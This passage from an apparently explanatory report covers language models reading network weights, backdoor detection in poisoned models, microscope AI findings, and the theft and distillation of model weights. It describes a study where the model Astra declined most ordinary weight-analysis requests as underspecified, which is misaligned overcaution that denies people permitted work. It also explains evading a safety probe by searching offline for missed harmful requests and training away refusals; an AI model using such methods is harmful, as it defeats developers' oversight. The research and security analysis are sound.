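Its arithmetic was often right. For example, it inferred that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Networks of this design store running statistics that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each step, so values near 0.9³ = 0.729 suggest three steps.

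Opus was much less reliable about what the pictures showed. It named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for the networks trained on CIFAR-10, but also for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It described another network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, as a classifier of animal photographs. It identified a green feature that favoured one output and called that output "frog", but the output was for trees.

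A further test changed only the order of the classes. CIFAR-10 normally puts its vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. The researcher moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which does not affect the network's accuracy. Opus correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, but it still named the outputs according to the usual order. For example, it labeled automobile and truck as deer and horse, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong. This was a single run, but the errors are hard to explain unless Opus took the names from its memory of CIFAR-10.

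A weights file contains no class names, so any reader has to get them from somewhere else. Tracing the calculation from the pixels to an output might at least show what sort of shape the output responds to. Opus reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. Working through 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader in one reply, so it is unclear whether Opus lacked understanding or just computing power.

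### Access to weights and the ability to compute

Liu and Yang (2026) separated these two factors in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They had planted a relationship in most of the data sets, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high, and asked Astra to find it.

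Given the weights as text and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a simple threshold in all three attempts, but a relationship between two values in only one of three. When it failed, it had usually worked out how the network behaved around one typical patient and assumed it behaved the same way for everyone.

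With a tool for calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 attempts, including those on the largest networks. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. The 39 successes include 12 attempts in which the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. For these networks, white-box access added nothing to what a capable auditor could learn by running the model.

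That result may not extend to language models. A network with at most 20 inputs, each with a known meaning, is easy to test thoroughly, while black-box tests of a language model can miss a backdoor.

Liu and Yang also found that a model can appear unable to read weights because of how it was instructed. Without tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a biased part of a network, arguing that the task was not fully specified. After they added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 requests.

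### Weight Oracles

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights. They started with a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and trained it on thousands of tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 2,000 weights. Each row of weights took the place of a word in the Qwen model's input, with a label for the matrix it came from.

The first task was to predict a tiny transformer's output for a given input. When the Qwen model had to compute a whole block of the transformer in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, the same as a classifier that ignored the block's weights. Kabra and colleagues then had the Qwen model do only the five multiplications by weight matrices, one per pass, while ordinary code did the steps in between. This combination was 99% accurate on transformers the model had not seen before. The experiment shows that a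 language model can take in weights accurately, but it reveals nothing about the transformers that running them would not, since any computer can do the same multiplications exactly.

The second task has more practical value because it does not require knowing which inputs to try. Kabra and colleagues trained the Qwen model to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" about transformers that had various harmless peculiarities but no backdoors. They then tested this "oracle" on 50 clean transformers and 50 with backdoors. On the scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.93 for a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds, some of them designed to leave fainter traces.

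Simple statistics can do as well as the oracle when they suit the attack. In the mixed test, one scored 0.927 on the standard backdoor, compared with 0.889 for the oracle, but only 0.445 on a weaker version, where the oracle scored 0.774. The oracle also doesn't need an earlier version of the model for comparison, unlike most methods that read weight differences.

False alarms are a serious problem. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean models. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had such a backdoor, the oracle would flag about nine of them and about 198 clean ones, and it could not identify the trigger. Kabra and colleagues also expect that feeding in whole weight matrices will become computationally impractical beyond a few million weights.

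### Networks that a language model wrote

Some networks are much easier to read because a language model designed them. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra three times to write a network to play Breakout, and the networks scored 514, 550 and 307 points. The network that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps had scored 25, although better-tuned training can reach several hundred.

Astra first devised a rule, which was to predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there, and then expressed it in weights. In the Breakout network from the MIT study, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, whereas ordinary training leaves almost none at zero. Goworek and colleagues had two agents translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

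Writing weights works poorly when no simple rule exists. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits had an average accuracy of 50%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82% accuracy, and ordinary training gives 97%.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, used rebuilding to test whether someone understands a network. An agent wrote transformers for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and improved each over many rounds without training. Another session described the best model for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the model from only the description and the task.

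The sizes of the rebuilt models indicate that the descriptions conveyed how the originals worked. On average, the rebuilt models had 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for models built without a description. The rebuilt models also answered every test question correctly, but that alone proves little, because the agent could already solve these tasks without a description.

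These networks were very simple, however. The one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers reuses three hidden units to repeatedly subtract the smaller number from the larger. A 200-word text holds at most about 10,000 bits, while the K2-Horizon "7B" model could hold about 32 billion bits of memorized data, so no short description could be enough to rebuild the model. The same test might still work for one small circuit inside it.

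### From thousands of weights to billions

The K2-Horizon "7B" model has about 500,000 times as many weights as one of the MIT game networks. An agent cannot read them all as text, so it has to choose which ones to look at or write code to analyse them.

Goworek and colleagues tried the first approach on models with 190 million weights. They trained one model on clean text and poisoned two others to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, which could open the files but not run code, had to identify which of two models was poisoned. It was right in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they appeared only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right 17% of the time.

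Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour correctly. As evidence that the first poisoned model had been tampered with, it cited rare tokens that had received training there but not in the clean model. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. Much as Opus did with the frog, it had found a real difference and misinterpreted it. The test included only one poisoned model of each kind, so the ten correct answers are weak evidence of how Astra would do with others. In 23 of 32 attempts, Astra picked out which small add-on set of weights made an 800-million-weight model lie or run scams. With add-ons that had a hidden trigger, it did no better than chance.

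Language models can work with the weights of larger networks when they can use code. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Agents can do calculations on the weights, but a monitoring system limits or prohibits running the network. Scores run from 0 to 1, and agents lose points if they damage the network's other abilities or change more than an edit needs.

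| Type of task | GPT-6.1-sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (10 tasks) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Writing networks (6 tasks) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Repairing networks (13 tasks, 9 of them for GPT-6.1-sol) | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5 tasks) | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Compressing networks without data (8 tasks) | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The reading scores are averages over networks of different sizes, so they do not show that agents can read a model with 7 billion weights. Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents read small networks well but cannot yet repair language models reliably. The score of 0.49 for recognising impossible edits is about what guessing would give. The scores are also lower bounds, because any run the monitoring system flagged counts as zero until a person reviews it.

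The MIT study's largest successes also depended on code or on running the model. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model until it could see attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones and exist only while the model processes a text. From this evidence, there is little reason to expect that a language model could read billions of raw weights directly, and more reason to expect that agents will apply known interpretability methods to large models faster than people can.

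### Single neurons

How much that work costs depends partly on what the agents have to examine. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because most neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Late in 2026, two studies challenged this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that represents one concept when positive and another when negative does not count as mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

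If this holds for other models, reading weights could take much less work. Neurons are already in the weights file, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained on a large number of activations, and its features only approximate what the model computes. The K2-Horizon "7B" model has 442,368 neurons, so describing the positive and negative side of each would take 884,736 short descriptions. Agents could do this repetitive work once for an open-weight model and share the results. Methods that use the weights alone would benefit too, because the list of tokens a neuron promotes is much easier to interpret if the neuron does only one thing.

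If 10% of this model's neurons had no main job, about 44,000 would still be hard to describe. An auditor also needs to know how the neurons work together, which their separate jobs don't explain. In the Whac-A-Mole network, for example, Astra found every hole but didn't work out how the player hits a mole.

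## Learning new science and new strategy from a model's internals

If a model can learn things that no person knows, people could train one only to study what it learned, and never deploy it. This idea is called microscope AI, and its best-known advocate is Chris Olah. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) gave the first full statement of it, when Olah was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah credits Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind it, and Nick Cammarata with the name.

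Hubinger explains the idea with Google Translate. Users normally want its translations, but a microscope would show them what the model learned about languages to produce those translations. The motive was safety, because an AI agent acts in the world and can do harm, whereas a microscope only models data, and people decide how to use what they learn from it. Olah expected agents to be more competitive and thought microscopes unlikely to replace them.

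Olah also guessed that a model's concepts become clearer as it improves, until it reaches roughly human level, and then become alien to people while remaining clear. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. It studied a chess model with 270 million weights and found human ideas such as control of the centre in the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers that make the model play so well. If other models are similar, their most valuable knowledge will be the hardest to read.

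### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to show that its network nevertheless encodes many human chess concepts. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept nobody has thought of. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) therefore searched for concepts without using labels.

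Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the two. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations t moves into the better and worse continuations, they wanted the v with the smallest

‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every t

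Keeping ‖v‖₁ small leaves most of the numbers in v at zero. (The formula as written also allows v to be all zeros, so a working version has to exclude that case.) For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added worse continuations that branched off at later moves, to make v more likely to represent a single idea.

This produced far too many directions, most of them familiar or useless, so the researchers narrowed them down:

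1. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Any idea that explained the disagreement was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. They tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose the same move as the final one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
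3. They tried to rebuild each remaining v from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1%.

Fewer than 18 candidates in 1,000 would pass the last two steps. The third step shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, but it doesn't show that no human knows the concept.

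### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

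| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with it from g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The extra move helps White because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Even so, Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what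 the puzzles had in common.

A study of four people can show that this kind of teaching is possible, if the gains came from learning the concepts. But the second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, since there were only four per concept. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think players of this strength already do so. When they taught the earlier networks, they included a comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such group for the grandmasters.

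The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But they found eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The researchers call their result a proof of concept. Outsiders cannot repeat it on the same network because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but they could try the method on Lc0, an open-source reimplementation.

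### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a finding from Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights. The neuroscience company Prima Mente had trained it on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente used Pleiades to process these fragments from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and trained a classifier to detect the disease from the model's activations.

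Goodfire wanted to know which property of the fragments the classifier relied on. Probes could accurately recover both methylation and fragment length from the activations. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, and gradients to measure how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

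Researchers already knew that methylation differs in Alzheimer's, and Goodfire had expected it to dominate. Researchers also knew that fragment length carries information about other illnesses. It is an active research topic in cancer, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020) examined it after strokes. According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

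To test the idea, Goodfire set Pleiades aside and built a simple classifier from seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements, of which it kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. It then tried this classifier on 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA, and compared it with similar classifiers built from other properties. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing:

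| Properties used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire also tested its final classifier on Parkinson's disease. The classifier scored 0.51, no better than guessing, so it may be picking up something specific to Alzheimer's.

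The OPTIMA data were independent, but the analysts were not, and I would not lean on a ranking whose confidence intervals overlap this much.

An earlier study, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), does not support the finding either. It compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found no significant difference in median fragment length (167 and 165 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA). Goodfire used a finer measure, the spread of lengths region by region, so both results can be right. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Tests on larger groups are under way.

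### Viral DNA in a genome model

Evo 2 is a model with up to 40 billion weights that learned to predict DNA sequences from all domains of life, without labels marking genes or other structures. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers, then looked for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with a known biological role.

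Researchers found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for parts of proteins. The gene-boundary features also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. Biologists already knew about all these structures, and a search that starts from known structures will mostly find those.

One feature came closer to a discovery. It responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was also active in regions that contained genes typical of prophages but that geNomad, a standard tool for finding viral DNA, had not marked as viral. And it responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store for immune defence, even after the researchers scrambled those pieces. The feature therefore seems to depend on more than memorized viral sequences.

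*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a separate team, tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes and gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and geNomad, which does not use Evo 2, scored about 0.79. So the feature does detect prophages, but biologists already have a better tool for finding them.

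### Findings the owner has not noticed

Prima Mente built Pleiades and knew how well it worked, but not why. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow down a huge number of signals that the model might have been using. An article in the trade publication GEN described the cell types that the fragments came from as predictors of Alzheimer's, but a simple classifier based on cell type did little better than guessing in the OPTIMA test.

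Goodfire was working with the owner. A buyer, a thief, or anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could do the same kind of analysis without telling the owner. Any of them could publish a discovery or build a product on it before the owner knew it existed, even if the owner might later bring a trade-secret claim.

Anyone can study Evo 2's internals, because Brixi and colleagues released the weights, code and training data, and the sparse autoencoder is also public, as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*. Lindsey and colleagues show what outsiders can do with such models. They scanned their 80 genomes with a range of genome models and found 305 regions that at least two models flagged but that were missing from the published list of prophages. After checking each region by hand, they judged 22 to be likely prophages. Most of the others had weak signals or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA.

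But the weights alone are often not enough. A thief would need DNA from people with and without Alzheimer's to repeat Goodfire's analysis, and that data does not come with the weights. Schut and colleagues' method used earlier versions of AlphaZero, which a thief who stole only the final version would not have. Chess is otherwise an easy case, because a stolen network can generate its own games and a strong engine can check any new idea. In biology, the thief would still have to test any hypothesis on patients or in a laboratory.

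### Whether running the model would have been enough

A sceptic could argue that running these models on well-chosen inputs would have revealed the same things as looking inside them. This is plausible for Pleiades. A researcher could shorten the fragments without changing their methylation and see whether the diagnosis changed. Goodfire does not report trying this. The researcher would first have to suspect that fragment length mattered, but that was a reasonable guess given its use in cancer research, and anyone with the patient data could have tested it without Pleiades. Goodfire describes the benefit as "hypothesis triage", meaning that studying the internals helped it decide what to test first.

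Brixi and colleagues learned a good deal about Evo 2 from its outputs. They changed single letters of DNA near the starts of genes and measured how much this lowered the probability the model assigned to the sequence. The probability fell sharply when they changed the three letters that mark the start of a gene. Further along, the effect rose and fell every three letters, which matches how cells read genes, three letters at a time. This experiment, which needs only the model's probabilities, shows that the model has learned some of the same gene structure that the features represent. But the researchers knew where the genes started and what to look for, whereas the prophage feature can point to a region that nobody had thought to examine.

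Chess players have long learned from engines by analyzing particular positions with them and studying their games. The grandmasters in the experiment also learned from AlphaZero's moves, since they never saw its activations. The researchers used the network's internals only to choose which positions to show them and to group those that shared an idea. That selection helped the earlier networks, which improved more after training on the chosen positions than on random ones. But a good coach would not pick positions at random. Schut and colleagues did not run the fairer test of comparing these grandmasters with a second group taught from AlphaZero games that a coach had selected.

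## What a thief gains from stolen weights

If people can read a model's weights, a thief may be able to extract the developer's methods, private training documents and unnoticed discoveries, as well as running the model. This could happen years after the theft. Security planners have mostly assumed that someone who steals a model wants to run it.

### RAND's framework for protecting weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out what has become the usual way of rating an AI company's defences. It lists 38 routes by which attackers could get at weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It also sorts attackers into five classes according to their resources:

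| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but more access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
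| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

Each security level matches a class of attack. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not a leading intelligence agency, which could mount more than 100 class 4 operations a year. RAND defines level 5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most class 5 attacks.

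RAND prioritizes protecting weights mainly because a thief could use them to run the model. The thief avoids the main expense, training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model without restrictions or monitoring, the thief then needs only computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

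A thief can read how many layers the model has and how wide they are from the shapes of the matrices in the file. The shapes do not show every detail, such as which function the hidden units apply.

### Research methods as a separate asset

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It calls these algorithmic insights and excludes weights and raw datasets from the definition. The report argues that stolen weights are useful at once but give the thief only one model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

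Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved each language model they later built. To benefit, they would also have needed the computing power, data and engineers to build a model, or a buyer who had them.

The report lists 44 attack routes, of which 38 come from the earlier framework. The six new ones are:

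- information that former employees take with them
- conversations that draw researchers into revealing too much
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance devices inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

Most of these work because an insight can be small enough to overhear or remember, while weights take up gigabytes or terabytes.

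None of the 44 routes leads from stolen weights to an insight. The closest is model extraction, which uses a model's answers to work out its weights or architecture. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include weights among the places where an insight can reside, and they note in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Their framework also requires a company to protect its weights adequately before it adds protections for insights.

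The list may have this gap because of when the researchers compiled it and whom they consulted. They held their main workshop in May 2025, before many of the current reading tools existed. Of the 20 specialists who took part, they report one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, and most of the others worked in security. They also warn that the list is not exhaustive.

The gap matters to companies that protect their weights and their research insights at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company with level 4 protection for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The opposite choice, protecting insights more strongly than weights, becomes riskier as interpretability improves, because a thief might steal the weights to learn the insights.

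They also advise companies not to train models on highly sensitive insights without a review, and to keep any such model inside the same security boundary, because its outputs could leak the insights. This precaution becomes more important too. For example, if a thief stole the weights of a coding assistant trained on a company's entire codebase, output filters would no longer help. The thief could guess the opening lines of a source file and use beam search to continue them, as Cooper and colleagues did with *Harry Potter*. This would recover only strongly memorized code, which might be a small part of the codebase.

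### What a stolen file yields today

For now, a thief gains far more by running a stolen model than by studying its internals. They can use it for anything, train it to stop refusing requests, and sell access to it. They can also prefill its replies, which revealed planted secrets better than interpretability tools did in most of the experiments that tested this.

A thief who reads the weights also gets the architecture, some memorized text, and hints about what the developer focused on in later training. The thief learns much less about the training recipe, because methods for estimating the mix of training data have worked only roughly and only on small models. Reading the weights may reveal a scientific finding, but the thief would usually need outside data, such as patients' DNA, to recognise it.

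Reading could, however, make a partial theft worthwhile. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes copying them easier to notice and stop. At 100 megabits per second, Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about 35 hours to transfer. A thief needs nearly all of a model to run it, but may need less to read it. Avrahamy and colleagues' method for finding a neuron's concepts needs only that neuron's weights and the unembedding matrix. In the K2-Horizon "7B" model, the output weights of all the neurons in one layer take up about 100 MB, compared with 18 GB for the whole file. The thief's readings would be less reliable than Avrahamy and colleagues', because the thief couldn't check them by running the model on example texts.

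### Keeping the file until the tools improve

A thief can keep the file and read it later. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they are able to. Weights suit the same approach because even Kimi K3 fits on one drive, and the holder can try every new reading tool on it.

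Interpretability tools have already improved enough that a thief might learn more by re-examining stolen weights later. Activation Oracles, for example, identified secret words planted in models more often than earlier methods that examined a model's internals did. Someone who had stolen such a model before the oracles existed could have gone back to it with the better tool.

The owner can do little about this. A company can train a new model without a particular secret, or withdraw the old one, but the thief's copy still contains the secret. A leaked password is different, because the stolen one stops working once the owner changes it.

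The harm depends on how long the secret stays valuable, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. Some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, while some stay valuable for years. If a thief steals a model in 2026 and can't read its secrets until 2031, a training trick will probably be common knowledge by then, but a patient's medical record will still be private. A backdoor's trigger would be useless if the company had retired the model, unless the model's successor had learned the same trigger from the same data.

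Running a stolen model also becomes less valuable over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the same performance would take 1/64 of the computing power after four years. A model that cost $200 million in computing to train could then be matched for about $3 million, even if hardware got no cheaper. By then, the main reason to keep the old weights would be the information in them.

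Better tools cannot recover everything. A model that can store only a few bits per parameter never stored most of its training text, so no future method can extract that text from the weights. Some of what the model did store may also stay hidden, as most of the secret strings did in the small networks that had learned to reject near misses.

Encryption might not rule out delayed reading either. A thief could copy encrypted weights as they moved between data centres and wait for a way to break the encryption. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include encryption designed to resist quantum computers among their level 4 measures for insights.

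### Probes, feature dictionaries and notes

A developer that studies its own models produces materials that would help a thief interpret them, including probes, sparse autoencoders with a label for each feature (often called feature dictionaries), and notes on which features mattered. These materials do not fit neatly into either of RAND's categories, because a probe is not the model, and a note about what one model learned about biology is not a technique for building better models.

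In practice, probes, feature dictionaries and their labels are about as hard to protect as insights, because they are small and researchers need them every day. For a model that passes lists of 4,096 numbers between its layers, a probe has 4,097 numbers and takes up about 8 KB. A dictionary with 65,536 features for the same model would take up about 1.1 GB, and its labels would need only a few megabytes. RAND's level 2 requires companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops, but a file of labels could easily end up on a laptop if nobody had classified it as sensitive.

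A thief with the weights could rebuild some of the model's interpretability tools. Researchers have trained Activation Oracles and natural-language autoencoders for mid-sized models in hours or days, so stealing such tools would save an intelligence agency little time.

The notes could be worth much more, because they contain the results of a search that the thief might not know to make. Goodfire's main finding from Pleiades is that the lengths of DNA fragments in blood may help to detect Alzheimer's. Someone who stole only that finding could start testing it without the model.

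Suppose a company monitors its live service with a probe trained to detect requests for help with weapons. A thief with the weights and the probe could search privately for harmful requests that the probe misses, then send them to the live service. With the weights alone, the thief could train a similar probe but would not know how closely it matched the real one. The company can remedy this by replacing the probe, much as it would a password. Keeping probes and weights on separate systems would also help, because a probe measures a direction in one particular model's activations and cannot be used without that model.

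Earlier versions of a model deserve protection too, because many of the more successful reading methods need one for comparison. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that old checkpoints (copies saved during training) can end up with weaker security than the main copy. A thief with versions from before and after unlearning, for instance, could find out which subjects the developer had tried to remove.

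### How well companies protect their weights

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. According to Faisal, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

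Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to an exact rating, because an outsider can miss both strong defences and serious flaws. But Anthropic's own August risk report, as Faisal describes it, supports the general conclusion. The company said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It also said that no leading developer was secure enough against such attackers. The state attackers belong to class 4 or 5, so Anthropic does not appear to dispute that it falls short of level 4. RAND puts insiders in class 3, so the admission also raises doubts about level 3.

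Stronger security would slow the companies down. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Restricting employees' access would affect interpretability in particular, because researchers need a model's weights or activations to study its internals.

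Some measures also take years to put in place. A standard for level 5, now in its first revision, concentrates on those that companies must plan far in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Its drafters want level 5 to remain achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they expect that some requirements may need government help. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies have begun recruiting from the intelligence services.

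In its 2024 report, RAND cited leaks of model weights at Meta and Mistral, and judged that at least one, possibly both, involved a model among the best of its day. More recently, Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's systems. They worked for the security firm Hacktron AI and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), but there was no report that they took weights.

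Real thieves who got that far might have gained insights but not a model. Code would also make weights stolen later more useful, because it can supply architectural details missing from the weights file.

### Theft compared with distillation

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without breaking in. In a joint advisory from September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have done this since at least late 2024, extracting billions of tokens from American models and using resellers and proxy services to get round restrictions. The agencies say this made the companies' own models faster and cheaper to develop.

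Anthropic has published figures for three of the six. It identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax, according to The Next Web. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses the cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes that companies built to protect their weights.

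Distillation is often an easier way to get a capable model than stealing weights, but it is a poor substitute for someone who wants to examine the original model's internals.

| | Stealing the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A way into the developer's systems | Accounts, and money for queries and training |
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy of one version | A different model that imitates the original's answers |
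| Subjects the original refuses to discuss | Open to the attacker, who can train away the refusals | Mostly missing, unless the attacker gets past the refusals |
| What the developer can do afterwards | Very little about the stolen copy | Block accounts and limit what later replies reveal |
| What the attacker can read | The original's weights and activations | The weights and activations of the imitation |

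The small "exclusive or" network illustrates the last row. Suppose someone sends it all four possible inputs and trains a new network on the answers. The new network might compute

g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + g₂

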